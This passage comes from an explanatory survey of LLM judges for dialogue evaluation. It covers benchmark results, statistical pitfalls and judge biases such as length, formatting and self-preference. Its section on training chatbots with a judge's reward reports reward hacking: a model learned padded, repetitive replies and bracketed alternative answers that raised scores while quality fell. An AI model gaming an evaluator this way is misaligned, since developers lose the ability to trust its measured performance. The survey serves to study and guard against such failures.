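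The F1 for dialogues that have the fault is more informative. The judges scored nearly as well as people at detecting false information, repetition and unintelligible replies, but even the top models scored below 0.4 on missing empathy and missing common sense. The human standard is the agreement between two annotators, so it exists only for the four languages that had two.

Mendonça and colleagues suggest that this is because lapses in empathy and common sense leave few obvious traces in the wording, and because empathy is partly a matter of opinion. Differences of opinion can't explain the result for common sense, though. Annotators agreed more about common sense than about repetition, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 to 0.66 compared with 0.28 to 0.40 (like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), yet the judges were much further from human performance on common sense.

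In one French dialogue, a user had spilled coffee on his keyboard, and the chatbot told him to scrape it off with a spatula or a bread knife. The annotator marked this as a lapse in common sense and rated the dialogue 3. Judges also report faults that people reject. In a Chinese dialogue, the chatbot recommended cocktail bars to a user who had just got her driving licence. GPT-4.1 labelled this unsafe and lacking in common sense, because it might encourage drink-driving, and rated the dialogue 2, while the human rating was 5.

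### What changes when GPT-4.1 picks the test cases?

GPT-4.1 had given the top rating to more than 80% of the dialogues in every language except German, where it was 70%. Because a random sample would have contained few faults, Mendonça and colleagues used GPT-4.1's labels to pick dialogues with a balanced mix of faults, scores and chatbots.

This favours GPT-4.1. Suppose 100 dialogues contain a fault, and GPT-4.1 and an equally good judge each find 60 of them, with 36 found by both. If the benchmark contains only the 60 that GPT-4.1 found, GPT-4.1 has a recall of 1 and the other judge has a recall of 36/60 = 0.6. The real effect must be weaker, because people supplied the final labels and could mark faults that GPT-4.1 had missed.

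Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also cite GPT-4.1's overall recall, the highest of all the judges, as a reason to trust its labels on the full collection. But the selection probably raised that recall. Faults that GPT-4.1 tends to overlook are also likely to be rare in the benchmark, so every judge may miss more faults in ordinary conversations than it did on the benchmark.

The twelve judges were current in 2025. The slightly newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, as measured by Spearman correlation, on Daily-MTD, the set of everyday conversations that Tang and colleagues used to test MTDEval. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better than any of these.

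### Small models in the DSTC12 competition

Entrants in DSTC12, a 2025 competition, had to build evaluators that score whole conversations on ten dimensions, using only small open models. The test set had 120 conversations between students and six chatbots from late 2024, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on topics such as finding an apartment or handing in homework late.

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* compares the two participating teams with the organisers' baseline, a Llama model with eight billion parameters and a simple prompt. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human scores.

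| Dimension | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.377 | 0.310 | 0.312 |
| Non-repetition | 0.385 | 0.107 | 0.222 |
| Relevance | 0.234 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Curiosity | 0.225 | 0.369 | 0.006 |
| Talent | 0.096 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| Capability | 0.068 | 0.128 | 0.172 |
| Empathy | 0.065 | −0.079 | −0.118 |
| Proactivity | −0.025 | −0.146 | 0.019 |
| Skill | −0.096 | −0.225 | −0.109 |
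| Trust | −0.112 | 0.007 | 0.241 |
| Mean, ignoring minus signs | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
| Mean, counting minus signs | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

The organisers ranked the evaluators by the mean that ignores minus signs, in case a team had given higher scores to worse conversations on some dimension. Under this rule, an evaluator that tends to give more skilled chatbots lower scores for skill earns as much credit as one that tends to give them higher scores. With minus signs included, the baseline still ranks first, but the two teams swap places.

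Ignoring the signs also raises the mean of an evaluator that scores at random. With 120 conversations, its mean correlation with the human scores would be about 0.07 on average under the organisers' rule, and about 0 if the signs counted. Only ten of the thirty correlations are larger than about 0.18, the level needed to pass the usual 5% significance test with this many conversations, although the organisers describe most of them as statistically significant. All three evaluators pass the test on overall quality.

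These weak results are partly due to the human scores. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* that only one person scored each conversation. The relevance scale also ran from 0 to 100 in the training data but from 1 to 10 in the test data. Most of the training scores for relevance fell between 6 and 10, which suggests that some people had used a ten-point scale. If so, an excellent 9 out of 10 would rank below a poor 30 out of 100, and a model trained on these scores would learn the wrong order.

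The organisers also report that every evaluator favoured Mistral's chatbot, while people ranked it significantly lower. They think this is probably why correlations fell so much between the development and test data, but they don't know why the evaluators favoured it.

Misjudging one chatbot can greatly lower Spearman's coefficient. Suppose people rank six chatbots, and an evaluator puts the sixth first but keeps the others in the right order. The other five each move down one place and the sixth moves up five, so the squared differences in rank add up to 5 × 1² + 5² = 30. The coefficient drops from 1 to 1 − 6 × 30/(6 × 35) = 0.14.

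### Ratings from the users themselves

Most meta-evaluation benchmarks use ratings from outsiders who read the conversation afterwards. In *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations*, Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict the ratings that the participants themselves gave. They used about 13,000 spoken conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot from Amazon's Alexa Prize, a contest for social chatbots. Users could rate the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. The table shows Pearson correlations with these ratings on about 1,300 conversations held out for the final test.

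| Evaluator | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.225 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.264 |
| Conversation features | 0.308 |
| Panel of Experts, fine-tuned | 0.325 |
| Features and both fine-tuned models | 0.404 |

Panel of Experts is an older evaluator of single replies, built on RoBERTa, with separate add-on modules for five kinds of conversation. Before fine-tuning, its scores had almost no correlation with users' ratings. The seven conversation features are the number of turns and six yes-or-no marks, such as whether the user sounded confused, got angry or corrected the chatbot. Together they predicted users' ratings better than the fine-tuned Qwen model did. The best evaluator was a separate model based on decision trees that combined all the inputs. Its correlation with users' ratings was 0.404, which means it accounts for only about 16% of the variation in them (0.404²).

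The prompted Qwen model gave nearly every conversation a 2 or a 3 and never gave a 5, although the prompt instructed it not to be afraid of giving one. Conforto-López and colleagues suggest that it was comparing a chatbot from 2023 with better recent ones. Harshness alone wouldn't lower the correlation, but using almost only two of the five values lowers it because a good conversation and an excellent one then get the same score.

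Users' ratings are harder to predict than those of outside annotators, probably for several reasons. The users heard the chatbot's voice, waited for its answers and sometimes saw pictures on a screen, but the evaluator had only a transcript. A polite conversation may read well even though the user never got to talk about the film she had in mind. Users also had no common guidelines, and because only one user rated each conversation, researchers can't average out differences in strictness.

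A correlation of 0.4 with users' ratings isn't necessarily worse than one of 0.5 with trained annotators' ratings. Some of the unexplained variation in users' ratings is noise that no evaluator could predict. The rest reflects things that matter to users but don't show in a transcript, so annotators who read only the transcript would miss them too.

### Why do correlations range from 0 to 0.9?

Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite results. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six language models write therapy conversations in the style of motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two annotators with a background in clinical psychology rated 120 of the conversations from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Two LLM judges did the same, and the table shows their Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

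| Quality | GPT-5 Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to the method | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In *MultiTalk* (2026), speech models took the place of one participant in recordings of real meetings, phone calls and dinner parties. Gemma 4 31B read the transcripts and scored the models' contributions. On 100 samples, its final scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.898 with human scores, and the correlation was at least 0.84 for each of the three groups of qualities that made up the final score. Qwen3.5-27B's final scores had a correlation of 0.846.

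Gemma 4 may be a better judge than GPT-5 Nano, but it probably also had an easier task. The five speech models were weak and uneven, with average final scores from 2.5 to 13.2 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for the real participants. One model scored 0 for contributing anything of value. Rating a relevant remark above silence or nonsense is much easier than ranking several competent therapy conversations.

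#### A narrow range lowers the correlation

A judge's correlation with human ratings can fall even if its errors stay the same size. In the table, the judge is off by exactly one point on every conversation, too high on half of them and too low on the rest.

| Human ratings | Judge's ratings | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 8 | 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7, 9 | 0.91 |
| 6, 6, 8, 8 | 5, 7, 7, 9 | 0.71 |
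| 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6, 8, 7, 9 | 0.45 |

If the judge's errors are unrelated to the human ratings, the correlation is

r = √(V/(V + E))

where V is the variance of the human ratings and E is the variance of the errors. E is 1 in every row, while V falls from 5 to 1 to 0.25. This is called range restriction. It also means that MEDAL's correlations would probably be lower on a random sample of its dialogues, because Mendonça and colleagues deliberately chose dialogues with a wide spread of scores.

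Range restriction can explain the result for empathy in StoryMI. The human empathy ratings averaged 4.97 out of 5 for one model's conversations and 4.95 for another's, so there was hardly any variation for a judge to predict. Range restriction is a poor explanation for the result for adherence to the method. The two annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.79 on adherence, which would be very unlikely if nearly all the conversations had deserved the same rating. The judges gave high adherence scores to almost every conversation and missed differences that both annotators saw.

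#### Agreement can rise while the correlation falls

In *ES-MemEval*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed a ceiling effect, with most ratings at the top of the scale, while testing chatbots that give emotional support over many months. GPT-4o judged 30 conversations for each of two versions of a Mistral chatbot. One version had the user's full history in its prompt, and the other retrieved only the most relevant earlier sessions. For the full-history version, GPT-4o gave exactly the same rating as people 70% of the time, with a Spearman correlation of 0.61. For the retrieval version, exact agreement was higher, at 86.7%, but the correlation was only 0.20.

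For example, suppose people give 27 of 30 conversations a 5 and the other three a 4. The judge also gives 27 fives and three fours, but only one of its fours matches a human four. They agree on 26 of the 30 conversations (86.7%), yet the correlation is just 0.26. If two of the fours had matched, agreement would have been 93.3% and the correlation 0.63. Because a single conversation can change the correlation this much, a correlation of 0.20 from 30 conversations is very uncertain. High agreement is also weak evidence here, since a judge that always answered 5 would reach 90%.

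#### Averaging raises the correlation

The number of people who rate each conversation also matters. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of r with any one person's ratings, and any two people's ratings have a correlation of p with each other. If everyone's ratings vary equally, the judge's correlation with the average of k people is

r/√((1 + (k − 1)p)/k)

If a judge's ratings correlate at 0.40 with one person's, and two people's ratings also correlate at 0.40 with each other, the same judge's correlation with the average of five people is 0.55. It is higher because averaging cancels some of the individual differences that no judge could predict. The DSTC12 and Alexa studies had only one rating per conversation, which makes their correlations look worse next to GPT-4's 0.73 on SODA-EVAL, which was measured against the average of five people.

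Averaging over all of each chatbot's conversations raises agreement even more, as ADEM showed with a near-perfect correlation across its four sources. A correlation between these averages can be the right measure for a developer who only wants to rank chatbots, but it doesn't show that the evaluator can pick out a bad reply. MultiTalk's final score averages over many qualities, which probably also helped Gemma 4, since errors on different qualities can partly cancel.

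#### Some qualities are easier to judge

Agreement still differs between qualities when the judge, the conversations and the annotators are the same. Meng and colleagues suggest that depth and progress leave visible signs in a transcript, such as a conversation moving beyond opening remarks without repeating itself, whereas naturalness and empathy depend more on tone. This fits the MEDAL results, in which judges did well on false information and repetition and badly on empathy. The StoryMI result for coherence fits less well, because contradictions and gaps in logic are also visible in a transcript. Human coherence ratings may have varied too little to show a correlation.

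### Is the judge as good as another annotator?

A developer can't tell from a correlation whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators. There is no agreed threshold, and a correlation of 0.5 could be excellent on a task where people barely agree but poor on one where they agree closely. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead proposes testing whether the judge does at least as well as another human annotator would. The test needs at least three human annotators who have all rated the same 50 to 100 items.

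The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge's rating or that annotator's is closer to the other annotators' ratings. Suppose three people rate a reply 4, 4 and 2, and the judge rates it 3. When the third person is left out, the remaining ratings are both 4. The judge is one point away from them and the third person is two points away, so the judge wins this comparison.

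For each annotator, the test calculates the share of items on which the judge was at least as close to the group as the annotator was, and the share on which the annotator was at least as close as the judge. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper and faster. It beats the annotator if its share plus this allowance exceeds the annotator's share by more than chance would explain, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues call the average of the judge's shares the average advantage probability, which can also be used to compare judges.

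This standard is stricter than correlation because it penalises constant errors. A judge that rates every reply one point too high would fail the test if the annotators usually agree. The test becomes easier when they disagree. In the example, the judge's 3 also beats each of the people who gave a 4, since it is midway between the other two ratings. A judge that gives middling ratings could therefore do well on qualities that divide people, such as empathy, without being able to tell good replies from bad ones. It makes sense to report the correlation as well.

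Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets of text and images. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on nine of the ten. That standard is easy to meet with up to 24 combinations per dataset, and a developer who tries many prompts should confirm the best one on new items. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than open models such as Llama 3.1. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, but asking the model to reason step by step did not bring a similar benefit.

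Crowdsourced conversation ratings often come from different people for each item, so the original test can't be used on them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) works with such ratings. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human ratings for each, replaces one of them with the judge's rating, and compares agreement within this mixed panel to agreement within the all-human one. The judge passes if the mixed panel's agreement is not meaningfully lower. About 100 items are often enough. On real datasets, LLMs passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

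Both tests need more human ratings than many dialogue studies collect. The original test needs at least three annotators per dialogue, and MEDAL has at most two. The DSTC12 and Alexa conversations have one rating each, so we can't measure how well humans agree with each other and compare a judge against that.

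## What errors do evaluators make, and what happens when chatbots are trained on their scores?

Averaging over many conversations mostly cancels random errors in an evaluator's ratings, but not systematic errors, which shift the ratings in the same direction each time. An evaluator that favours long replies will rank a wordy chatbot too highly however many conversations are averaged. Training on the scores makes this worse, since the chatbot can learn to produce whatever the evaluator overrates.

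*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance on checking LLM judges that Google issued in October 2026. The guidance advises developers to have the judge score the same text several times, compare its verdicts with experts' using a measure that corrects for chance, and use more than one judge. Repeated scoring finds only random errors, so it would miss a consistent bias, such as always adding a point for length.

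### Length, order and formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured several biases in five judges, including two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, scoring 0.24 to 0.44 on an index where 0 means no length preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers (−0.12). All five preferred a complete answer to one that was cut off 88–100% of the time.

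The preferred length also depends on the task. In Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026), a company's report on its own benchmark, the answers judges picked for one document-analysis task averaged 6,422 tokens and the rejected ones 3,405. For language detection, the picked answers averaged 58 tokens and the rejected ones 268. These figures don't prove bias, because a thorough analysis may need to be long and naming a language takes one word.

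The usual remedy for length bias is to compare replies of similar length, as Tang and colleagues did when they built MTDEval's training pairs. This takes little effort, but it also hides real wordiness, a common fault of recent chatbots.

The order in which answers are shown now affects evaluators' scores less than it once did. Soumik's index for position bias was at most 0.04. Over 54,334 judgements, Fronset found an average score of 7.87 for the answer shown first and 7.73 for the one shown last. That gap could still change which answer wins when the scores are close. Judging every pair in both orders removes most of the effect but doubles the number of judgements, and a developer has to treat contradictory verdicts as ties or discard them.

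Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study, with an index of 0.10 to 0.76. The effect mostly favoured text with headings, lists and other markup over plain prose. A judge with this bias might score a bulleted list above two kind sentences for someone who has just lost a pet. Removing the markup before judging is easy, but the judge then can't penalise an out-of-place list.

Soumik also tested nine remedies. The largest gains in agreement were 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o and Gemini Pro showed no statistically significant gain. With a low-cost combination of remedies, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per judgement, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $0.015.

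### Favouring the same model family

A judge may rate its own replies highly because it favors them or because they are better. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own replies an average of 4.5 and a rival's 4.1, while people give them 4.3 and 4.2. GPT-4o's gap is 0.4 and the human gap is 0.1, so the remaining 0.3 suggests self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) separated the two causes statistically, using expert human ratings and nine LLM judges on more than 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in their families.

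Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that judges favoured stories by models from their own family only slightly.

A developer can use a judge from a model family that supplied none of the chatbots. This has little downside if another provider's model is good enough, but it doesn't remove preferences that different families share. In DSTC12, every evaluator, whatever its design, favoured Mistral's chatbot.

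Panels of judges have the same limitation. If k judges have equally large errors, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With five judges and ρ = 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5, for five times the cost of one. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Measuring their errors, as opposed to their outputs, requires some human labels, because good judges also agree when they are right.

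### High scores for nearly everything

Many judges accept responses they should reject. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, describes tests of 14 models that had to decide whether feedback written by other models was valid. The judges recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but were much worse at catching invalid feedback.

A developer who knows how often a judge accepts good replies and how often it accepts bad ones can correct the judge's average score. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of good replies and 60% of bad ones, and 80% of a chatbot's replies are good. The judge accepts 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 88.8% of all the replies. From that figure, the developer can calculate the true share of good replies as (0.888 − 0.6)/(0.96 − 0.6) = 0.8. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports a more elaborate correction of this kind, fitted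 on five datasets with human labels. It cut the largest error in the estimated quality of a model to 1.2 percentage points, about half that of the best panel of 14 models. This kind of correction doesn't identify which replies the judge wrongly accepted.

A single correction to a judge's scores may not work for every quality it rates. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with people on 242 customer-service conversations. The judges' scores for user experience were 1.8 to 2.3 times as high as the human ones, but on two safety measures the human scores were higher, by up to a factor of six. Human labels for such corrections are slow to collect. Singh and colleagues' annotators took roughly 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, so 100 conversations would take one person 40 to 60 hours.

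### Fluent but false replies

In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a fluent reply that should have failed, in which a speaker asked about a weekend in Paris praises the Great Wall and the Chinese food. An LLM judge gave it 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for a reply about the Eiffel Tower and French cuisine. The judge evidently gave little weight to the reply describing the wrong country, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

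Google's guidance recommends a separate request for each criterion, so that good style can't raise the score for accuracy. Checking rules separately can also catch violations that an evaluator misses when it checks many rules at once. In an example from *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when the same rule was part of a long list.

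These inconsistencies were nearly always on the lenient side, and they increased with the number of rules for every model tested. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. Scoring ten criteria in separate requests costs about ten times as much as using one request, and it doesn't help when the judge doesn't know the relevant fact.

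### Unusual replies and repeated words

Conversation is also difficult to evaluate because many different replies can be good. In an example from *SLIDE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one speaker mentions the Dragon Boat Festival and explains when it takes place, and the other replies, "I did not hear about that." People gave the second reply 4.70 out of 5, but four LLM judges based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave it between 2.25 and 2.75.

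Evaluators also make the opposite error, overrating a bad reply when it repeats words from the dialogue history. Asked who would look after a dog or a cat, a speaker replies, "Will you look after me once I get old?" People gave this reply 2.00, while one GPT-3.5 judge gave it 4.00.

Zhao and colleagues measured both errors using DailyDialog++, a dataset whose adversarial replies share words with the conversation but don't fit it. They compared prompted LLMs with DistilBERT, a small model they had trained on the same dataset. The table shows the share of each kind of reply that each model classified correctly.

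| Model | Good replies | Adversarial replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 91.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | 80.4% | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemini | 80.6% | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Small trained model | 91.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |

GPT-4 rejected nearly a fifth of the good replies, while the small model accepted nearly a tenth of the bad ones. The small model had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of similar examples.

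The model turned each history and reply into vectors and learned partly from the distances between them. If a good reply is at distance d₁ from the history and an adversarial reply is at distance d₂, this part of the training loss is max(d₁ − d₂ + m, 0), where m is a margin. With m = 0.5, d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.6, it is 0.3, and it falls to zero only when the adversarial reply is at least 0.5 further from the history than the good one. The model's final score is 1 − s + p, where s is the reply's distance from the history, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the reply is good.

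### Combining a small model with a large one

SLIDE uses the small model's score if it is at least 0.5. If both the small model's score and the LLM's score are below 0.5, it uses the LLM's. If only the small model's score is below 0.5, it averages the two. The reasoning is that the small model is better with good replies and the LLM is better with bad ones.

The small model accepts 91.8% of good replies and 9.7% of adversarial ones, while GPT-4 accepts 80.4% and 2.6%. With equal numbers of good and adversarial replies, 90% of the replies the small model accepts are good, compared with 97% for GPT-4. The small model's rejections are right 92% of the time and GPT-4's 83%. These figures favour relying on GPT-4 when it accepts a reply and on the small model when it rejects one. SLIDE does the reverse, so GPT-4 can't overrule the small model when it accepts a bad reply.

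DRE replaces the fixed rule with two adjustments. It first adds the small model's results to the LLM's prompt, and the LLM returns a score and an estimate of how much those results influenced it. DRE then multiplies the LLM's score by a coefficient based on the small model's score. For example, the small model's score is 1.7 when s = 0.2 and p = 0.9, which raises the final rating, and 0.3 when s = 0.8 and p = 0.1, which lowers it.

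Three people rated 600 replies from each of three datasets. The table shows Spearman correlations with their ratings.

| Evaluator | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.666 | 0.707 | 0.727 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.472 | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| SLIDE with GPT-3.5 | 0.674 | 0.695 | 0.718 |
| DRE with GPT-3.5 | 0.688 | 0.748 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.666 | 0.729 | 0.736 |
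| SLIDE with GPT-4 | 0.704 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| DRE with Claude 3 Haiku | 0.703 | 0.737 | 0.739 |
| DRE with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.643 |

SLIDE outperformed GPT-4 only on DailyDialog++, where people had written the replies. GPT-4 had written the added replies in the other two datasets, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this gave it an advantage as a judge. So for DRE, they used other LLMs as judges and had native speakers revise the test replies.

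DRE raised GPT-3.5's correlations a great deal, but they were only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than those of the small model alone, which is the fairer comparison. DRE helped newer models less. With Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 or a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as the LLM, it did worse than the small model alone on both PersonaChat and Topical-Chat.

The Paris example is also hard to interpret. DRE lowered the score for the reply about the Great Wall from 4.3 to 1.2, although the small model alone had given it 3.4. Training the small model took about three hours on one graphics card. The large open models took one to three minutes per reply on the same card, which is slow for scoring a whole test set and far too slow for training a chatbot.

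### Training a chatbot to please a judge

A chatbot rewarded with a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 76,052 examples from DailyDialog to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations.

They first looked for qualities that a judge could score reliably. They dropped intention and style because Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated weakly with people's (0.34 and 0.35), and kept similarity of meaning to the real human reply and completeness of information, where the correlations were above 0.5. Claude was too expensive to use in training, so the judge was another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose scores on these two qualities had a correlation above 0.5 with Claude's. This is weak evidence that Qwen's scores agree with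 people's, because if Claude's correlation with people and Qwen's correlation with Claude were both exactly 0.5, Qwen's correlation with people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

For each conversation, the chatbot wrote 16 replies, and training made the replies with above-average rewards more probable. The reward was the sum of the two scores, with a maximum of 2. The reward rose to about 1.4 when the chatbot replied directly and about 1.8 when it reasoned first.

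The replies got worse. They became very long, repeated details or whole turns from the conversation, and asked needless questions. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, which improves the chance that one of them contains what the real person said. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the chatbot learned others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge would probably have delayed the problem, though the experiment doesn't show for how long.

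The alternative was to reward the model for giving a high probability to the real human reply. Without reasoning, this is ordinary fine-tuning. With reasoning, let x be the conversation, y the real reply and z the model's written thoughts. The probability of y is an average over possible thoughts, which is hard to optimise directly, so the training maximises a lower bound:

log P(y | x) ≥ E[log P(y | x, z)]

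where E is the average over thoughts the model might write. Suppose two equally likely thoughts give the real reply probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The left side is log 0.25 = −1.39, and the right side is (log 0.4 + log 0.1)/2 = −1.61. Training favours thoughts that make the real reply more probable and needs no judge.

Two people then compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which.

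| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded by log-probability | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The log-probabilities favour the last two methods, which were trained on them, so the human comparison is better evidence. It shows a large gap between the judge-trained models and the rest. The difference between the last two methods is too small to mean much with 100 conversations.

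One example suggests what reasoning can add. When a child had a rash, the fine-tuned model had the mother suggest that the child go to the doctor, while the reasoning model had her call the doctor and stay at home.

This method suits a chatbot meant to imitate people, but it is less obviously right for one that should be more patient or better informed than the people in its training data. The judge's task was also unusual, since it compared replies with a human reference, so the failure doesn't prove that every dialogue judge is a bad reward.

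### When people confirm some of the gains

In *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) had more success with an evaluator trained on human ratings. Users had rated 1,600 Japanese conversations from 0 to 10 on twelve impressions, such as empathy, trust and ease of continuing. A model that was prompted but not fine-tuned gave every test conversation the same score on two of the twelve. A fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters had Spearman correlations of 0.76 to 0.89 with the users' ratings. A version with 1.8 billion parameters reached only 0.32 to 0.55, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

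The team used the larger evaluator to train two Japanese chatbots, calm and youri, on one impression at a time. In PPO training, the evaluator scored replies as the chatbot produced them. For DPO, the preference method used for Themis, the evaluator picked the better of two replies before training began. DPO raised the evaluator's scores by about half a point on average, while PPO hardly changed them.

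For each impression, one person then ranked 100 sets of replies. For empathy, calm's DPO replies did at least as well as its original replies 84% of the time. For ease of continuing, the evaluator's average score rose from 6.71 to 7.24, but the human ranking got worse, and the DPO replies did at least as well as the originals only 47% of the time. These percentages count ties as successes, so even 50% would be a poor result.

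Naturalness also improved for only one of the chatbots. Averaged over the twelve impressions, DPO raised calm's naturalness from 2.47 to 2.74 out of 5 but left youri's almost unchanged (2.08 before, 2.04 after). PPO lowered youri's to 1.80.

Yoshida and colleagues found that the evaluator gave high scores to dull replies such as "Yes" if they sounded natural, and they suspect this is why PPO produced such replies. The Qwen judge had instead encouraged long-winded replies, and banning those would not have helped the Japanese chatbots.

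### Using one evaluator for training and testing

In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025) introduced TACT, a dataset of conversations that move between small talk and tasks such as booking. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TACT, then trained the model further with DPO on 3,009 pairs of replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had picked the better reply in each pair based on qualities such as sensibleness and interest.

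Gemini also judged the final test against GPT-4o, in which the model won 23.2% of comparisons before DPO and 40.9% after it. Yoon and colleagues chose Gemini because it was independent of the models under test, but the DPO model had learned from Gemini's choices. Some of the increase may therefore reflect preferences particular to Gemini.

Ten people also compared the DPO model with GPT-4o, and it won 70.1% of 77 conversations. This rate is not directly comparable with the 40.9% from Gemini, which judged the full test set and could call ties, while people had no tie option on any single quality. If about 42% of Gemini's verdicts were ties, leaving them out would raise the model's win rate to about 70%. People did not judge the model from before DPO, so their preference for the finished model over GPT-4o may not be due to DPO.

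An evaluator's score is a poor test of a chatbot trained on it. Suppose each reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with variances V and E. If training selects replies with high scores, only a share V/(V + E) of the rise in score is a rise in quality. This share is the square of the evaluator's correlation with true quality, so with a correlation of 0.5, three quarters of the apparent gain is error. A second evaluator with independent errors would, on average, show only the real gain. With reinforcement learning, the share due to error can be even larger, because the chatbot can discover new kinds of replies on which the evaluator's errors are larger.

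The second evaluator has to make different errors from the first, and switching to another model doesn't guarantee that. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found a similar problem in search, where LLM judges were significantly biased towards results ranked by other LLMs. A developer who trains on one judge should therefore test with a judge from another model family and have people compare a sample of replies from before and after training. The human comparison matters most. In the Qwen experiment, the judge's reward rose throughout training, but the chatbot did not win once in the final comparison.
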